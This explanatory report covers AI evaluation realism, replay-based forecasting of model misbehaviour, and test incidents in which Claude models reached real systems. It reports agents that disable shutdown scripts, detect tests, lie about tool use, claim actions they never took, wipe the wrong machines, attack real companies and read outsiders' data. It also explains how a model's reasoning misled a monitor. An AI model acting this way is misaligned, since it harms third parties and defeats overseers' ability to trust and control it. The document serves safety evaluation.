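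Real materials helped far less in a scenario about shutdown. The agent has access to disable the shutdown script and learns that a newer model is about to replace it. Even with the real materials, the win rate was close to zero. The researchers then rewrote the scenario so that the agent first makes progress on a long programming project, and the alert appears at the end of an ordinary tool result. This raised the rate to 15.0%. Adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%, and the task still looked like a test.

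When the judge compared pairs of real transcripts, it consistently rated those with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. Testers therefore cannot expect a shutdown test to reach a 50% win rate against everyday coding sessions. A fairer target is the win rate of a real transcript with equally unusual content, if testers can find one.

### Comparing the measures

Researchers measure evaluation awareness and realism in three main ways, and each has a different weakness.

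| Measure | What the testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated suspicion | Count sessions in which the agent mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test | Misses suspicion that the agent does not write down |
| After-the-fact rating | Show a model one finished transcript and ask how real it looks | Sometimes labels real use as a test |
| Paired judging | Show a model one test and one real transcript and ask which is real | Depends on the judge and on which real transcripts it sees |

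Stated suspicion is the only one of these measures that captures what the agent did without prompting. In the UK institute's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and 26.5% when it did not. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but it may have suspected a test in its reasoning, which the researchers could not read.

After-the-fact ratings are convenient because they need no comparison set. However, when Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate real transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it confidently labelled some as tests, including ordinary Claude Code sessions. Testers therefore need to know how real sessions score before they can interpret a low rating for a simulated one. The ratings also clustered around a few values, whereas win rates varied smoothly enough to show small improvements.

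A judge that compares a test transcript with a real one can identify the test correctly from clues that have little to do with realism. In a variant with one test transcript among many real ones, the judge detected that the test was longer than the others. The researchers dropped that variant, but a pair can contain similar clues. If all the company's real sessions come from one programmer, the judge may recognise that programmer's style.

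The win rate is roughly related to the AUC, since both involve pairing a test transcript with a real one. An AUC of 0.89 means that the test transcript gets the higher "test" score 89% of the time, which corresponds to a win rate of 11%. The figures will not match exactly, because a judge that sees both transcripts can compare them directly.

### Critique refinement and DISH

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tested two further ways to make Petri convincing. In one, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool response, and a copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiments, the auditor developed four drafts in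 parallel, revised each twice and used the winner of a knockout contest.

The other method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), concerns the software around the target. Souly and colleagues had imitated Claude Code, but DISH runs the target inside the real product and intercepts the traffic between the two. The target receives the same system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders as in real use, while the auditor still controls what happens. The table shows the realism win rates.

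| Target model | Critique refinement, about 149 general scenarios | DISH, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

The researchers tested DISH on so few scenarios that only its gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining the methods gave every model its highest win rate in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

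Many of these coding scenarios involve unusual tasks, such as a chance for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, so the researchers also recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions from their first messages. With the task held constant, the better of the two methods still left Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20%. The UK institute's simulation had fooled earlier models on ordinary tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the set-ups differ, but simulated workplaces may need rebuilding as new models are released.

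In a related experiment, more capable models were better at picking out the tests. Each model judged the tests it had taken, and the win rate was the share of pairs in which it failed to pick out the test. Before refinement, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. After eleven rounds of refinement, Opus 4.7's score for stated suspicion fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%. Testers who relied on that score would have thought the problem was solved, even though the win rate was still only 11%.

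Refinement can also weaken the test, because the auditor is supposed to create a particular temptation and the easiest way to make a session look normal is to leave it out. The audits' adherence to their instructions, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other models. The realism gains remained in scenarios where the auditor followed its instructions, so departures from them don't explain the gains. Testers should still confirm that every session they count contains the temptation.

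### What greater realism does to the results

Critique refinement increased concerning behaviour in Gemini 3.5 Flash and both Claude models, and reduced it in GPT-5.5. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the Claude models had been hiding something, because the content of the tests had also changed. In one scenario, the target is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. The original version stated this openly, and every model refused to help. The refined instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop, and Sonnet 4.6 ranked some sellers before it detected the problem and stopped. That failure matters, but it could have happened either because the request was harder to recognise as illegal or because the scenario was harder to recognise as a test.

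GPT-5.5's improvement has a similar explanation. In the original version of a power-station scenario, it found falsified emissions figures and alerted the regulator against a director's orders. The refined version contained no such orders and no falsified report in progress, so the situation that had provoked the drastic action never arose, and GPT-5.5 raised the matter internally. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), whose work Ahlqvist and colleagues summarise, found that sabotage by Gemini agents fell to almost nothing when they made the environment more realistic and also removed nudges to misbehave. Because they made both changes together, their result doesn't isolate the effect of realism either. To measure that effect, testers have to keep the hazard identical and change only the surroundings.

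Some failures appear only in long sessions with enough tools. The refined audits were longer, and in them Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken. In one, it told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The original audits of the same scenarios were too short, and offered too few tools, for this to happen. Testers should therefore run sessions in the invented company that involve several hours' work and many tools, and compare the agent's closing report with the log of its actions.

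## Replaying past use to predict how a new model will behave

A company that already runs a similar product can test its next model by replaying the conversations people had with the old one, instead of inventing tasks. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It tested the method on several models in its GPT-5 series and now publishes the resulting forecasts when it releases a major model.

### The method, step by step

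Suppose a user pastes a list of travel expenses into a chatbot and asks for the total. Williams and colleagues would use that conversation as follows:

1. They pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the old model. Software has already removed account details and other identifying information.
2. They keep the conversation up to that message and discard the old model's reply, along with everything after it.
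3. The new model writes its own reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
5. A grader model with fixed instructions checks each new reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

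One behaviour on the list is calculator hacking. In the expenses example, the model would use its browser tool as a calculator to work out the sum, but behave as if it had searched the web.

The replay stops after one reply because the user's next message responded to the old model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The full study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 behaviours, ranging from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered the revised forecasts used in the published results. GPT-5.4 had been released by then, but no one on the team had looked at the real rates.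 The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

### From a count to a rate

For example, a company might replay 100,000 conversations with a new model. If a grader flags 12 replies in which the model falsely says it sent an email, the estimated rate is 12 per 100,000 replies.

If the conversations are independent, the 95% range runs from about 6 to 21 per 100,000. At a true rate of 6, the company would see 12 or more cases only about 2.5% of the time, and at 21 it would see 12 or fewer about as rarely. At these rates, a product that sends a million replies a day would make about 60 to 210 false claims daily.

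This range covers only sampling error and assumes that the replay is perfect. The errors in earlier forecasts are a better guide to the total error. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so if the company's replay is as good as OpenAI's, there is roughly an even chance that the real rate lies between 8 and 18. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and an error that large would put the real rate at about 250. Replaying more conversations narrows the sampling range but does not correct a bias in the replay.

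The grader makes mistakes too. If a reviewer reads the 12 flagged replies and finds that the model did send the email in three of them, the estimate falls to 9 per 100,000. To find out how many cases the grader misses, the company can plant known examples among the replies and count how many the grader flags.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

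| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error from reusing the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
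| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate tripled between the two models, and the replay showed this almost exactly. For calculator hacking, the replay suggested that the problem had nearly gone away, but it had tripled.

Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's established test, which uses prompts that provoked bad behaviour from earlier models. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the established test did so in 7. This improvement matters because OpenAI uses the established test in its launch decisions.

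Reusing the previous model's rates was a stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecast was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall on the preregistered measure. Many rates had barely changed, so the old ones were already good forecasts. Real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the replay was closer for eight of those.

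However, a developer learns which rates changed only after release, so it has to decide beforehand whether to believe a forecast of a large change. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. The published rates show that five of these moved in the predicted direction. The replay suggested that the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) would fall, but they all rose.

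One problem is that this comparison sets a replayed rate against a real one. If the replay produces too few cases of some behaviour, that behaviour will appear to fall with every new model. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI therefore replayed the same kind of traffic with both the old and the new model and compared the two replays, so that any bias affecting both equally would cancel out. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% in GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by a similar proportion. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. With 20 behaviours, this threshold could flag about two changes by chance.

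The automated audit has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that auditing a replay for that model would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example of a fairly common behaviour.

### Separating simulation error from changes in use

A forecast can fail because the replay does not reproduce the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying the model on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's.

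Suppose, with invented figures, that a behaviour's real rate is 30 per 100,000. Replaying the new model on the old model's conversations gives a forecast of 10, and replaying it on its own conversations gives 12. The second replay has the same user requests as real use, so apart from sampling noise, the gap between 12 and 30 must come from the simulation, which adds error by a factor of 2.5. Both replays use the same simulation, so the gap between 10 and 12 comes from the change in conversations, which adds error by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the two factors gives the full error, a factor of 3.

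The errors can also cancel. If the forecast from the old conversations had been 24, the full error would have been only a factor of 1.25, even though the simulation would have been just as poor. A developer that checked only the final forecast would have thought the simulation was good.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error in predicting calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem with the simulation was that it generated replies with different software from the real product. They have since fixed this, which is easier than correcting for unpredictable users.

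Misbehaviour rates also depend on what people ask. They often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better.

Improving the simulation can also make old forecasts impossible to check. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed its pipeline so much that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with how the model actually behaved. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old grader and sampling software until it has checked the forecast.

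### Whether the model notices the replay

Because the user's words are real, a replayed chat gives the model few signs that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify finished conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It gave the same label to 99% to 100% of sessions from older test sets, mainly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

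The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. They found such thoughts in 0.08% of replayed chats and 0.12% of real ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of tests designed to reveal misbehaviour. Replay therefore largely avoids evaluation awareness in ordinary chat, at least for GPT-5.2. The problem returns when the model uses tools, because the original record can't supply all of the tools' responses.

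### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and a new model will not make the same calls as the old one. Reconstructing every outside system is impractical, and an unreleased model should not act on live ones. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, all from sessions where they could recover the full state of the code.

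The imitator needed four kinds of information to be convincing:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the imitator can return the same result. It can also repeat failures such as a dropped connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The record helps less when the new model takes a very different approach.
- **The codebase as it was at the time.** The imitator has a copy in a container, including files that the employee had not yet added to version control. It can run many commands there and return what really happens, so it does not have to guess how a command changes the files.
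- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This shows the imitator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The imitator can look up what a service would probably have returned, but cannot change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one replayed. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the replayed ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

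That is far higher than the realism win rates for invented coding scenarios, but the task was easier because each pair shared a real beginning and only the ending could look false. The researchers also improved the instructions for the imitator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the imitator may be particularly good at fooling this judge. In a second, more reassuring check, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the error bars of the real ones.

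OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would severely misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, taking actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In one real session, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

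OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Evaluation awareness is a more serious concern. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. After OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Suspicion is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but the check misses any suspicion that a model did not write down. The judge also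 mistook replayed sessions for real ones less often than in the original study, and the replayed sessions' win rate was 42.6%.

Newer models may be more likely to notice that they are being tested. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* now acknowledges that replay has the same problem as fixed tests, since an inconsistent tool response can reveal that the environment is artificial. The early result of 49.5% is therefore weak evidence about future models, and developers should measure realism again for each release.

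### What outside auditors can do

An outside auditor without ChatGPT's logs can use WildChat, the best public substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared how often behaviours occurred with the real rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

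An auditor could therefore use WildChat to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but should be cautious about using it to rank two similar models. The sample size also limits how rare a behaviour the auditor can detect. With 100,000 conversations, a behaviour has to occur about 3 times in every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two of the OpenAI researchers, examines where the public data fails. For six behaviours linked to agents and tools, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, because the average error for all misaligned behaviours was only 3.6-fold. The weakness is still unsurprising, since about two-thirds of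 the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

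WildChat lets auditors put the same questions to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that invents scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency towards serious misbehaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that everyday faults, such as made-up facts, may drive both rankings, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures. GPT-5.4 and a second judge, which produced nearly the same ranking, are also both OpenAI models, so they may share a bias when judging OpenAI's products.

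Auditors lack access to the real rates after release as well as to the conversations. Only the developer knows those rates, so an auditor who makes a forecast cannot check it alone. The evidence that WildChat works comes from OpenAI's private data. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

A reasonable arrangement would let the auditor choose the behaviours and write the grader's instructions before release. The developer would run the grader on its private conversations, publish the forecast, and run the grader again on real use after release. The auditor would see only totals, but the developer could not switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

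### Privacy, new products and rare failures

OpenAI published only totals from its chat study. It excluded temporary chats and other private traffic, as well as conversations with attached files, which its software could not process. These exclusions protect users or simplify the work, but they also limit what the forecast covers. If people save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the forecast may miss the failures those questions cause. Automatically removing names also can't guarantee anonymity, because what people write about themselves may still identify them.

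The method needs an earlier product with similar users. A company launching its first medical chatbot has no conversations to replay, and general chats from WildChat would contain few of the situations that matter. Replay can also fail when an established product changes too much. If a new model can make phone calls, old conversations will contain few requests for calls, so replaying them will reveal little about how the model behaves on the phone.

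Replaying past conversations also cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of containing at least one case. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including one. The grader would then have to identify that case, and if it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would also produce about 100 false alarms.

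New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common before an audit can reliably find them. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found none. They had calculated that a behaviour occurring in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assume that the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and their only evidence for this is the calculator hacking result.

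Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a serious failure is likely, then adjusting the estimate because those conversations are overrepresented. This would help estimate the rates of rarer failures, but only those that some past conversation could provoke. To look for others, OpenAI uses auditor agents that repeatedly alter a task until the model misbehaves. In such tests, models have used other people's credentials and replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user. These tests show that a failure is possible but do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

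## Keeping the test from doing harm

Replaying a chat with a new model harms nobody, because the model's reply goes to a grader instead of a user. Tests with live networks, moving machinery or real people produce better evidence about them, but a mistake during the test can hurt someone.

Removing the steel barrier between the walkers and the truck in the forklift hall would make the camera's pictures more realistic. But if the camera misses 1% of people, avoiding a collision in about 8 of the 800 planned crossings would depend on the driver or the walker reacting in time.

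Testers of AI agents face the same choice, because a sealed network cannot return everything the real one would. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Such tests can be riskier than ordinary use, because testers who want to measure a model's full abilities switch off the filters that normally block attacks.

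### Four tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in exercises in which the model had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

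In one exercise, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete the task on the practice system, found the real company's website and attacked it in four runs. It copied users' records and, in at least one run, deleted an account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise.

Anthropic later replayed parts of that run with small changes. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site refusing access reduced the rate to 23%, and an operator's note forbidding access reduced it to zero. Clear limits would therefore have helped more than more evidence that the target was real. Checking the invented name beforehand might have prevented the confusion.

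Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a company's live database. Early on, it had noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed each tool output separately to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions.

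The false statement in the prompt may have contributed by giving the model a reason to explain away such evidence. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. But instructions can lose their effect in a long session. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the limits was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

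An unnamed research model could not reach its practice target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the application as real. This was probably luck, because it stopped in only about one in twenty replays from that point. Testers should therefore not rely on a model to stop itself.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target. It tried to end the task, but the abort command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. It also entered an outside system and read one person's private information, and the session ended only when the token budget ran out. The test software also needed to detect that the target was down and end the session. Checking beforehand that the task was solvable would not have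 prevented this incident, because the model broke the target during the run.

### What went wrong besides the connection

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had also found that the models' reasoning about whether their surroundings were real was biased, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic made this assessment itself and relied heavily on AI graders, but METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

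Late detection made matters worse. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident, which the company found in August. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

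A monitor can also fail by relying on the model's explanation. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But in the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model wrote that it had caused harm. Testers should therefore run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

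### Sealing a software test

Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow only the connection to the model, and verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. A few attempts are not enough when the real test will run thousands of times. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 runs, 100 trial attempts have about a 90% chance of missing it.

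During the test, a live monitor should end any run that crosses the permitted limits. The supervisor also needs a way to cut the agent's network connection and revoke its credentials from outside, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation.

These precautions limit what the test can show. If the prompt forbids internet access, testers learn little about whether the model would have held back without being told. They can study that question on a simulated internet, but then the model may recognise the simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the models correctly treated at least part of the setting as fake. The newer models appear safer, but the percentages are poor estimates of how often any of them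 would take such actions on a real network.

### Stopping a machine

Singh and colleagues treat a test's boundary and the means of intervening in the test as separate parts of the set-up. In their example of a warehouse robot, a guarded work area and a segmented network form the boundary, and a safety relay trips if the gripper's contact force exceeds the permitted limit. The relay is needed because guarding the work area does not protect anything inside it.

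The forklift's emergency stop has to work even if the camera's software has crashed. If the button only sends a message to the camera's controller, a crash there disables both the camera and the emergency stop. The button should instead cut power to the drive and apply the brakes directly.

A trained safety operator can stop a run if a walker goes to the wrong side of the barrier or a load starts to slip, but cannot reliably stop the truck in time if the camera fails to recognise a person. An operator who takes one second to react needs 4.5 metres to stop the truck, while the camera can recognise a person as late as 2.4 metres away and still pass the test. If the operator waits to see whether the camera works, they will brake too late, but braking earlier would end the run before the camera had been fully tested.

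A light beam across the truck's route can react faster. If it triggers the brakes within 0.1 seconds, the truck needs 1.8 metres to stop, so the beam should be at least 2 metres before the barrier. The beam may trigger the brakes before a camera that would have signalled just in time, so testers should grade each crossing by the camera's own logged signal.

The first runs should also be slower. Reducing the truck's speed from 3 to 1.5 metres per second shortens its stopping distance from about 2.4 metres to about 0.8 and cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter. But the deployment claim covers speeds up to 3 metres per second, so these slower runs cannot count as evidence for it.

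Before anyone enters the hall, the testers should try every stop with the truck loaded, including while the camera is unplugged and while its controller is frozen. If the beam stops the truck 60 times out of 60, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 5%. At that rate, with 8 camera misses expected in 800 crossings, the truck would reach the barrier an average of 0.4 times. The average would be higher if one fault, such as a failed power supply, could disable both the camera and the beam. The barrier therefore must be able to stop a loaded truck at full speed.

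### The people in the test

The walkers volunteer, but the drivers in the field trial work for the warehouse owner and may feel unable to refuse. Someone other than their manager should ask them to take part, and a driver who declines should be able to use an ordinary truck without losing shifts or pay.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires people to give free and informed consent before they take part in real-world tests of high-risk systems under Article 60. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, testers must explain the purpose, possible inconvenience and expected duration. Participants can refuse or withdraw at any time without being disadvantaged. The European Commission notes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

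Bystanders are harder to protect. The Act defines the subject of a test as someone who participates in it, which may not include a delivery driver walking past the truck. The owner can keep visitors out of the trial aisles, but the trial then leaves out some of the people most likely to step out unexpectedly. In the Anthropic incidents, the people whose records the models read had no chance to consent, so anyone testing agents needs a plan for notifying outsiders and deleting their data.

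University researchers usually need approval from an ethics committee, but a camera maker may not have such a committee. In that case, it should find a reviewer who does not work on the product and has the power to refuse the trial. The reviewer should ask whether a safer test could answer the same question. For example, a crouching person moves very little, so a dummy might provide most of the same evidence.

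Agreeing to take part also doesn't give permission to use personal data. The camera films staff for three months during shadow operation, and the owner needs a legal basis for this under data protection law. The owner should tell staff who can see the video and when it will be deleted. Staff also need a promise that managers won't use it to judge their work.

Anyone in the hall should be able to stop a run without giving a reason. Testers should record every stopped run. If walkers mostly refuse the closest crossings, the completed runs will make the camera look better than it is.

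### Legal permission in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the rules for testing high-risk AI systems in real settings. The rules now provide three routes for such testing.

| Route | Systems covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57, inside a regulatory sandbox | Innovative AI systems accepted into the sandbox | A plan agreed with the authority, which may include supervised real-world testing |
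| Article 60, outside a sandbox | Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | A real-world testing plan and the safeguards in the article |
| Article 60a, outside a sandbox | Products under separate EU regimes, such as cars and aircraft | A national testing framework and a plan agreed with the authority |

The Omnibus extended Article 60 to cover the products in the table but left its conditions unchanged. The national market surveillance authority has to approve the test plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Qualified people have to oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

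The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* allows tests only in countries that choose to adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, but need not include the condition that outputs can be reversed. Omitting that condition makes sense for a car, because nobody can undo a braking manoeuvre.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the main obligations for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The consent rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Countries have until August 2027 to open a sandbox, so sandboxes may not yet be available everywhere.

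It is less clear which rules apply to the forklift camera. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in products covered by the Machinery Regulation. Before the field trial, the maker should ask the national authority whether the trial falls under Article 60a or only under machinery and workplace safety law.

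### Checks before the first run

| Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment | All four Anthropic exercises had an open internet connection that nobody had noticed |
| Let the model search for a way out inside a second sealed environment | OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw |
| Look up every invented company name and web address | Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name |
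| Confirm that the task is solvable, and end the run if the target goes down | Opus 4.6 disabled its target and then entered an outside system |
| Write limits as instructions and enforce them outside the prompt | The prompts set no limits, and reminders soon lost their effect |
| Try every stop, including the agent's own way to give up | Opus 4.6's abort command did not work |
| Run a live monitor both with and without the model's reasoning | Mythos 5's reasoning misled the after-the-fact monitor |
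| Time the backup stop with a loaded truck at full speed | A human operator would brake too late after a camera miss |
| Record who has consented and whom to contact if outsiders are affected | The models read the records of people who had never agreed to a test |

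## Running trials with people and their own tools

The forklift plan ends with a four-week field trial on two working trucks, because a few days in the hall cannot show how drivers behave once they are used to the camera.

Some problems appear only when people do their own work with their own equipment, and they can occur even when the recognition software is faultless. One driver may take corners faster because he expects the camera system to brake. Another may restart the truck without looking after three false stops in one morning. A developer whose coding agent asks for permission 40 times a day may approve a deletion without reading the request.

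Suppose the camera's maker also sells a cheaper version that sounds a buzzer instead of braking. If the camera recognises 99% of people in time but drivers respond to only 80% of the buzzes, the product protects about 79% of people. Staged crossings can measure the camera's recognition rate, but the drivers' response rate depends on how many false buzzes they have already heard that month.

### Designing the trial

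Volunteers are often people who like new technology or already drive carefully, so the owner should invite every driver, including night staff and agency workers, and record how many decline and why. If the drivers who most dislike false stops refuse to take part, the trial will make the camera look more acceptable than it is.

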